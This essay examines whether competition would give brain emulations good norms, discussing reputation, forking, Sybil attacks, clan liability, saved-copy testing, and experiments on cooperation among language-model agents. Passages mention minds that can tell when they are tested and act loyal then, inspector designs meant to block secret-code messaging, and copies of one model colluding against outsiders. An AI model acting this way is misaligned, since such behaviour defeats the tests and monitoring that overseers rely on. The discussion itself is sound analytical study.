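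Selective breeding doesn't need norms. The copies would help one another because of the kind of person they came from, even if nobody taught or enforced a rule. A norm spreads by cultural group selection if it helps the group that follows it, while selective breeding spreads whatever traits the owner wants. Both would favour a nurse who briefs the next shift. Cultural group selection would also favour one who defends a mistreated colleague, but the owner might prefer one who reports the colleague for complaining.

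Competition would still matter, because owners who chose badly would lose to those who chose well. But it would then select among owners' choices, and the workers' own norms would have little independent effect. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replies that the docility of emulations doesn't matter much for most of his book. That is fair for his chapters on cooling pipes and city layout, but not for norms, because docile workers would hardly enforce them.

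An owner who could choose her workers' dispositions might get their sincere consent to any terms, so needing their help would not pressure her to offer better terms.

Hanson expects the brain's complexity to prevent all but modest changes to emulated minds. He thinks an emulation might lose some interest in art, sex or parenting, but is unlikely to lose any large human capacity. He expects the features that support social life to be among the last to disappear. If so, owners could select among real people's characters but couldn't design new ones. A law that let emulations veto their own copying would restrict owners further, although employers could still choose whose copies to hire.

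The same power to choose emulations could serve better ends. Shulman (2012), in *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?*, wrote that it would be reassuring if the first widely used emulations were mentally stable, humane, and loyal to the existing order or to humanity. But the people choosing could also select emulations for servility.

### Conditions for human-like values

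Even strong selection between groups may not produce norms that people would admire. In a December 2025 talk, Beren Millidge, who made the earlier argument that competition gave people emotions such as friendship and anger, listed six conditions for competition among many AI systems to produce such emotions again. His list also applies to emulations.

His first condition is roughly equal power, so that several agents can band together against one. Copies of the same person would be equals, but an emulation and the owner of her hardware would not. Clans might stay roughly equal for some time. If one clan began with a thousandth of all wealth and doubled it every month, while everyone else's grew by 90 percent a month, the clan would need about eleven years to own half of all wealth, far longer than the emulation era might last. Until then the others could unite against it. Hanson expects shifting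 coalitions of clans to dominate the politics of firms and cities, which suggests he thinks no single clan would be strong enough to ignore the rest.

The second condition is that agents gain from dealing with one another. Clans with different skills would have plenty to trade, and emulations would begin with the varied wants that make human bargains possible. Millidge worries more about minds that each care about a single thing, such as paper clips or staplers. Near subsistence, clans would also compete for the same hardware, although a fast-growing economy would keep producing more of it.

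Cheating also has to be possible, because much of what people call morality exists to prevent it. Emulations might be able to read one another's surface thoughts, and Hanson expects them to do this within teams but to disguise their expressions from outsiders. Norms against cheating might then fade inside teams, where nobody could get away with it, but remain necessary between teams.

Agents must also remember past dealings and be able to communicate. Memory and reputation become complicated when a person who breaks a promise has a thousand copies. Communication would be excellent among emulations of similar speed in the same city, but poor between fast emulations and humans. To a mind running a thousand times faster than ours, a one-minute human reply would seem to take about 17 hours.

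The last condition is limited computing power, which gives people a reason to follow firm rules. Emulations could afford to calculate the expected profit from cheating only when the stakes were high. If hardware costs 10 dollars per subjective day, a copy that spends a month analysing a fraud costs 300 dollars. That is too much for a fraud worth 50 dollars, but trivial for one worth a million. So competition might preserve everyday honesty while making large betrayals more common.

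### Merging and complete monitoring

Millidge raises two possibilities that would undermine the whole list, one of which is complete monitoring. If AI systems could read all of one another's thoughts, deception might become impossible, and many values would no longer be useful. He thinks this might be good, which seems more likely if everyone can read everyone else. An owner who could read her workers' minds, while they couldn't read hers, would get obedience but have no comparable reason to keep her own promises.

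Agents might merge instead of trading. Millidge attributes the small size of human empires to the difficulty of coordination, since a pharaoh's general may decide to become pharaoh himself and tax collectors may keep the taxes. A mind that could send copies of itself would face less risk of such betrayal. Nobody knows how to merge two scanned brains, so emulations might rely on copies, but groups could still grow until only a few remained. If one group absorbed all the others, selection between groups would end.

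Millidge hopes that such a group would have widely appealing values, because minds with other values would refuse to join. This is selection by migration, so it works only if the minds are free to refuse. An owner could enrol emulations without giving them a choice.

A very large group might also suffer from what he calls mind cancer, when some members start reproducing for themselves. If one worker in a million in the first one-clan firm became a shirker, and shirkers left 1.5 successors to a cooperator's 1.4, they would need about 200 rounds to become a majority. Restarting everyone from an earlier saved copy would remove them. A member who could seize hardware and copy herself freely would spread much faster, so small lapses seem less of a threat to a clan than theft or rebellion.

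Human evolution may be a poor guide to how often these conditions produce good results. Nick Bostrom's 2004 essay *The Future of Human Evolution* criticises the view that evolution will keep moving in desirable directions because it has done so in the past. Its past success may have been luck, and even a reliable trend could end. The evidence is also biased, because people can look back only on a history that produced them.

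### Conduct between clans and towards humans

Competition among one-clan firms could easily favour sacrifice inside a clan, but this doesn't settle how clans would treat one another. Suppose two clans are equally devoted to their own members, but one is honest with outsiders and the other cheats them whenever it can. F_ST is 1 in both cases. As with human firms, the honest clan will win only if others can detect cheating and refuse to deal with cheats. Selfless members could even make a clan treat outsiders worse, as in Shulman's example of the surprise attack.

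Competition between larger groups, such as cities that each contain many clans, might favour honesty between clans. But if the same thousand clans supply workers to every city, the cities will have nearly the same mix of inherited dispositions, and F_ST between them will be close to 0. Any differences between cities would have to come from laws and learned norms, as they do among human cities. Hanson also expects most emulations to live in a few large city-states, so few groups would be competing. He expects the largest clans to discriminate against less common ones, so even the first emulation economy might have outsiders whom nobody had much reason to treat well.

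Biological humans would be outside every clan, so competition would favour treating them decently only if this helped the clans that did it, for example by attracting human investors. Bet On It's *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* compares emulations to employees and humans to shareholders, and notes that employees hardly dominate shareholders. But shareholders are safe because courts enforce their rights. Hanson expects total human wealth to rise quickly while the human share of all wealth falls, so a clan would lose less and less by ignoring human customers and investors.

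## Reputation, punishment and trust among minds that can be copied, forked and edited

Competition can favour honest clans only if outsiders can recognise cheats. Human cheats are fairly easy to recognise because each person has one body and one memory. A plumber who overcharges is the same person next year, his customers can warn their neighbours about him, and if a court fines him, he is the one who pays. An emulated plumber could work in forty homes at once, forget them all by evening and keep a spare copy of himself in storage.

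### How often victims must catch a cheat

Suppose two emulations trade with each other repeatedly. If both are honest in a round, each gains 3. If both cheat, each gains 1. If only one cheats, the cheat gains 5 and the other gets nothing. Economists call this a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Let d be the weight a trader puts on the next round compared with this one. It is lower if she is impatient or may not be around for the next round. Suppose a victim traces a cheat with probability q and then never cooperates with her again, so each gains 1 in every later round. If the victim doesn't trace the cheat, trade goes on as before.

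An honest trader expects 3/(1 − d) in total. A trader who cheats once gets 5 now and, from the next round on, 1 a round if the victim traces her and 3 a round otherwise. Honesty therefore pays when

3/(1 − d) ≥ 5 + d(3 − 2q)/(1 − d)

which simplifies to

q ≥ (1 − d)/d

At d = 0.9, victims need to trace only about one cheat in nine (0.11). At d = 0.5, they have to trace every one. At d = 0.3, which might describe a copy with an hour left to run, even tracing every cheat is not enough, because the copy still expects about 5.4 from cheating and 4.3 from honesty.

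People who are about to retire or move away are in a similar position, but most of them are in it only a few times in their lives. Hanson's spurs, which end or retire within a working day, would always be in it.

### Forks, erased memories and spare copies

Copying also makes cheaters harder to identify. Suppose an emulated accountant forks at noon, and by three o'clock one fork has emptied a client's account. Both have the same name, manner and passwords, and the same memories up to noon. If each blames the other, the client can punish both, including the innocent one, let both go, or pick one at random. With ten forks, picking at random would give the guilty one only a one in ten chance of punishment, just too low to deter a trader whose d is 0.9.

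The thief could also restore herself to the state saved at noon, erasing her memory of the afternoon. She would then sincerely deny the theft and feel no guilt, and even someone who could read her mind would find no memory of it. Victims could forget too. A firm that negotiates through spurs loses what they learned about who broke a promise, unless the spurs leave notes.

Punishment may also fail to change behavior. If a court imprisons a dishonest copy, her employer can start another from the same file and lose little more than the hardware. Turkana warriors can beat a coward and expect him to remember it on the next raid, but a replacement copy would not remember the punishment.

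### One mind under many names

Traders on the early internet faced a milder version of this problem, because anyone with a bad record could sign up again under a new name. Friedman and Resnick (1999), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, modelled it with a prisoner's dilemma in which strangers meet at random and can look up the full history of every name. Newcomers replace some of the players each round. Nearly everyone cooperates if names are permanent, because players who cheat in one round get cheated in the next, but if names are free, a cheat can escape this by coming back as a newcomer.

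A group can still discourage this by making newcomers "pay their dues". A veteran may cheat a newcomer, who has to put up with it, which makes an old name with a clean record worth keeping. On eBay, for example, a seller might wait for a newcomer's cheque to clear but ship at once to an established buyer. Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes, no other arrangement does noticeably better. If one player in ten leaves each round, the average payoff is about 95 percent of what full cooperation would give (1 − 0.1/1.9). Most of the 5 percent loss falls on newcomers who have done nothing wrong.

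The proof covers only populations in which fewer than 30 percent of players leave each round. A player's chance of staying has the same effect as d, so a population of copies with d = 0.3 would lose 70 percent of its members each round, and few copies would last long enough to earn back their dues.

Copying is also a better way to shed a bad reputation than changing names. Unless somebody records which mind each copy came from, a new copy of a trader can tell customers about the original's history if it is good and pose as a stranger if it is bad.

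Charging a fee for every new name would avoid mistreating newcomers, but Friedman and Resnick point out that a fee high enough to deter rich players may keep poor ones out. This would be a serious problem among emulations who earn barely enough to rent their hardware, since a wealthy clan might hardly notice a fee that the poorer emulations couldn't pay.

One mind can also pose as many, which the computer scientist John Douceur called a Sybil attack. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) considers networks that protect their data by storing it with several strangers, who may all be the same participant. It shows that without a central authority to vouch for participants' identities, such attacks are always possible except under unrealistic conditions.

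A network could, for instance, send every supposed stranger a hard puzzle at the same moment, so that one ordinary computer couldn't solve enough of them to pass as a thousand members. But a participant with a thousand times the computing power of the weakest member still could. Letting accepted members vouch for new ones doesn't help much, because a large enough group of false members can vouch for any number of others. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* sorted 90 papers that mention the problem, and about half of them either recommended a trusted authority or offered no solution.

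A clan of emulations could pass the puzzle test without trickery, since a thousand copies really are a thousand minds. But if a lender asks twenty references about a borrower and all twenty are recent copies of her, he learns little more than she could have told him. To find out how independent the references are, he needs a record of copying.

### Making the clan pay

If a copy won't be around to be punished for cheating, her clan could be punished instead. Suppose she can cheat just before she ends and gain 5 instead of 3. If the victim traces the fraud and stops cooperating with the whole clan, the clan loses 2 in every later round, which adds up to 18 at d = 0.9. A copy who cares about her clan as much as herself will then be honest if victims trace at least one cheat in nine, the same threshold as for a long-lived trader. If she cares half as much, they have to trace two in nine. If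 she cares a tenth as much, even certain detection won't deter her, because she counts the clan's loss of 18 as 1.8, which is less than the 2 she gains by cheating.

Clan liability depends on loyal members or on a clan that can control disloyal ones. A clan that had to pay for its members' frauds would at least have good reason to screen and advise them.

Medieval Europeans also held groups responsible for their members. Under the English system of frankpledge, men belonged to groups of about ten, and if one of them committed a crime, the others had to produce him or pay a fine. If a town refused to make a debtor pay, the creditor could often seize the goods of any merchant from that town. These rules gave neighbours, who knew a man and could put pressure on him, a reason to do so. But the seizures also made honest traders pay for other people's debts, and in 1275 an English statute banned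 them between the king's own subjects.

A clan's size would make this harder. If one member in a million commits a fraud each year, a clan of a billion commits about three a day. Traders who refused to deal with any clan that had ever cheated would soon have no one left to trade with. Victims would have to demand fines instead, and if they traced only one fraud in nine, each fine would have to be at least nine times the gain to deter fraud. A boycott may also be impractical if one clan supplies most of a city's electricians.

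The clan may not control the copy who cheats. A thief could run a stolen copy, or an employer could order a copy to lie and then delete her. Liability would then have to fall on whoever controlled the hardware, who is harder to identify than the person the copy came from.

### Registers, logs and who owns them

Friedman and Resnick propose that an intermediary issue each person only one certified name in each marketplace. The intermediary could certify a name without learning whose it was, using a cryptographic method that works like signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. People would distrust anyone without a certified name, so honest traders would want one.

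Among emulations, "one per person" has no clear meaning. If every fork can get a name, names are easy to get again. If each clan gets only one, no member can build a reputation of her own. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which is about liability for AI agents, proposes counting agents by looking for coherent bundles of beliefs and desires. By that rule, two forks would probably count as one agent a minute after they were made and as two agents ten years later, but it is hard to say when in those ten years the second should have to register.

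A log could avoid the question by recording when each copy started, whose copy she was, which machine she ran on and when she ended. Hanson expects emulations to want such reliable records, and thinks archived copies could help courts establish what somebody knew and intended. In the accountant's case, a court could run the copy saved just before the theft and ask her what she was planning.

But whoever owns the log and the archive could misuse them. If the accountant's employer owns them, he can prove that she stole, but she cannot prove that he broke a promise, because he can delete the five minutes in which he made it. If the clan owns the log, it can hide its own members' frauds.

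A public registrar would have less reason to favour either side, though it would know a great deal about everyone. It would have to be a monopoly, because one person could get a name from each of several registrars unless they shared their lists. Friedman and Resnick suggest auctioning the monopoly and auditing the winner. The parties to a deal could also each keep a signed copy of the same record, so neither could change it alone. This is probably the easiest protection against forgery, but it covers only what both sides agreed to write down, and a copied mind running secretly on unregistered hardware would not appear in any log.

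### Testing a copy before trusting her

A customer with a saved copy of someone could test her before dealing with her. The customer would put the copy in a staged version of the deal, give it a chance to steal and see what it does. Shulman describes such tests as a way for a superorganism to check its own members, but an outsider could use them too.

Suppose a contractor would steal on one occasion in a hundred, depending on her mood. Her chance of passing one test is 99 percent, but her chance of passing 300 is only about 5 percent (0.99³⁰⁰). If hardware costs 10 dollars per subjective day, 300 one-hour tests cost 125 dollars, which is reasonable when a large contract is at stake. Employers cannot learn that much about a human applicant.

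The test fails if the contractor can tell that she is being tested. Hanson expects emulations to agree to spend some of their time in simulations that they can't tell from reality. They would then suspect a test whenever something unusual happened, and he thinks this would make them especially loyal at such moments. That could deter cheating even when nobody was running a test. But a contractor might still guess that nobody would bother to simulate a chance for a small theft on an ordinary afternoon. A copy who passed the tests may also have changed since then.

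Handing over a saved copy is also dangerous, because the customer could keep her, question her or put her to work. Hanson describes a "safe" that would reduce this risk. One copy of each party goes into a sealed simulation, where the customer's copy examines whatever she likes. Only a single yes or no comes out, and both copies then end. The parties still have to trust the machine that runs the safe, and their copies must be willing to end there.

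Shulman's proposal for enforcing treaties is similar. Two hostile countries could inspect each other with mixed teams of copies, some loyal to each side. The team would run inside a program that protected it from tampering and whose code both sides could read. Every member would see the same camera feeds and could raise the alarm independently. They could send only short public messages, which would make it hard to communicate in secret code, and they would regularly return to a saved state. A country could then let them in without fearing that they would use what they learned to attack it.

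Inspectors who forget everything can't notice slow changes. If a factory used slightly more electricity each month, a team that had just returned to its saved state wouldn't detect the rise unless earlier teams had left detailed notes, which the rules on messages are meant to prevent. The host country also controls what the cameras see and could stage it to mislead the inspectors. An ordinary emulation who wanted to check on her employer could hardly afford such a team.

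### Agreements made before copying

An emulation can also settle some matters before she forks, when she expects to become both copies and so has a selfish reason to treat both fairly. She could divide her money, agree that each copy will be liable for the other's frauds, and deposit a bond that victims can claim. If victims trace half of all frauds, a bond of 4 is enough to deter a fraud that gains 2. If they trace one in nine, the bond has to be 18.

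Each copy would remember making the agreement, so it should bind her more firmly than a parent's promise binds a child. But the copy who ends up with the worse job may regret it, and an agreement can't cover everything that might happen after two lives diverge. Friedman and Resnick note that a bond requires some authority to decide when a person has forfeited it. An emulation near subsistence might be unable to afford a bond, and if her owner drafted the terms, her consent wouldn't mean much.

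### What it would mean to punish a copy

The philosopher Derek Parfit, whom Shulman cites, argued that what matters in survival is psychological connection, through memories and intentions for example, rather than strict personal identity. This view suggests that blame should also depend on psychological connection. A copy made after a theft remembers planning and committing it, so it seems fair to hold her responsible. A copy saved a week before the theft has no such memories, and punishing her would mean blaming her for what another person did.

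Even for copies made after the crime, it isn't clear how much punishment is right. Suppose a court sentences a thief to ten years and then discovers that she has made a thousand copies of herself since the theft. If each serves the full sentence, one theft leads to 10,000 years in prison. If they share it, each serves less than four days, and any thief could escape punishment by copying herself enough times. A fine on their joint property, if they had any, would avoid this problem.

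Deletion would punish some emulations more than others. An emulation who identifies only with herself would see it as execution, but one who identifies with her clan might see it as no worse than losing a day's memories. Deletion would therefore be least effective at deterring the short-lived, clan-minded copies whom Hanson expects to be common.

Clan liability punishes people who did nothing, even if copies are so alike that any of them would have done the same. Saved-copy tests could show whether they would have, but a disposition to commit a crime is not a crime, and a copy who steals in a simulation has robbed nobody. If emulations are conscious, the tests also harm the copies being tested. A customer who runs 300 tests to decide whether to hire one contractor puts 300 people under stress and then ends their lives. Owners could also make a copy suffer for subjective centuries at little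 expense, and outsiders might never know.

### Experiments with language-model agents

Nobody can test these ideas on emulations. The nearest available subjects are language-model agents, programs in which a model like the one behind ChatGPT reads a description of its situation and chooses an action. Developers can run many copies of one model, so researchers can study how the copies treat one another.

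An early example is *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024). Twelve agents running on the same model each started with 10 units of a resource. In each of 12 rounds, half of them could give units to a partner, who received twice the amount given. No two agents met more than once, so a generous agent could gain only if others rewarded its record. Donors saw what the recipient had last given, what the recipient's partner had given before that, and so on for up to three rounds.

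After each game, the richer half of the agents survived. Six new agents wrote their own strategies after reading those of the survivors, and the cycle continued for ten generations. Donations rose over the generations among copies of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They did not rise reliably among copies of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, and they fell among copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o, so being copies of the same model was not enough to make agents cooperate.

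Even Claude succeeded in only three of five runs. In those three, the first generation gave away 50 to 54 percent of its units on average, and in the other two it gave 44 and 47 percent. This looks like a tipping point in initial generosity, though five runs are too few to be sure. The Cognitive Revolution's *Claude Cooperates! Exploring Cultural Evolution in LLM Societies* puts Claude's results at 3,000 to 5,000 units, while full cooperation would have produced about 31,000.

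Vallinder and Hughes also let donors spend units to take units away from a recipient. Claude's agents rarely did so, yet they ended up somewhat richer on average. Gemini's agents punished in 14 percent of encounters and became much poorer. With a shorter record of past behaviour, cooperation weakened among Claude's agents and disappeared among Gemini's, as we would expect if it depended on reputation. But selection acted on individuals within a group and groups did not compete, so the experiment is evidence about reputation, not about cultural group selection.

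These models are now old, and newer ones are less generous. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four games like the prisoner's dilemma, telling each agent to maximise its own points. When agents met only once, all the models except the older GPT-4o defected nearly every time. The study then added arrangements that, in theory, let selfish players cooperate. The table gives the average scores, scaled so that 0 is what agents get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates.

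| Arrangement | Average result |
|---|---|
| Single meeting | 0.07 |
| Changing partners, with long records of past behaviour | 0.23 |
| Changing partners, with short records | 0.32 |
| Repeated meetings with the same partner | 0.59 |
| A mediator who can act for both sides | 0.70 |
| Contracts that transfer payments between players | 0.80 |

Reputation did worst, and it did even worse with longer records, the opposite of what Vallinder and Hughes found. The games and models differed, so it is hard to say which result is more typical. The agents also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record, whereas Friedman and Resnick's model requires newcomers to fare worse than veterans. So even an honest player among these agents would gain by taking a new name.

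Other recent work on reputation has mixed results. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) reports that self-interested agents sustained cooperation through gossip when each read the others' messages before acting. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026) concludes that current language models are too forgiving to judge reputation reliably, so they may fail to prevent exploitation in the long run.

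Copies that know they are copies may be able to cooperate without reputation. Suppose two traders meet only once, with the same payoffs as before, and each believes that if she cheats, the other will also cheat with probability b. Cheating then brings 5 − 4b on average and honesty brings 3, so honesty is better when b is above one half. This reasoning doesn't depend on future dealings, so it would work even for a copy with an hour left to run. Many philosophers reject it because one trader's choice doesn't cause the other's.

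In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues told agents how similar they were to their partner, from 0 to 100 percent, before a single prisoner's dilemma. Six of the nine models always defected at 0 percent and always cooperated at 100, and most of them switched at around 60 to 80 percent. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini defected even at 100 percent. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80 percent and not at all at 100, which is hard to explain, although each figure rests on only ten trials.

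Gemini and Claude cooperated even when the researchers said that the similarity score came from coin tosses or dice. Models that judged similarity for themselves tended to overestimate it, even when the two models had answered a difficult exam quite differently. Cooperation between copies would therefore be vulnerable to strangers who pretended to be copies. It was also much harder to achieve cooperation in a game with more than two players, which suggests that large clans may find it difficult too. Kundu and colleagues warn that agents who recognise their own kind might collude against everyone else.

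These agents differ from emulations in ways that matter for norms. Researchers told them to maximise points, and most of them remembered only what the researchers gave them. An emulation would have a lifetime of friendships and habits, would probably feel guilt, and might fear deletion. The models' training data also included a great deal about the prisoner's dilemma, so they may be repeating textbook advice. None of the agents in these three experiments could fork in the middle of a game, erase its own memory or come back under a new name, and abilities like these make emulations hard to hold to account.
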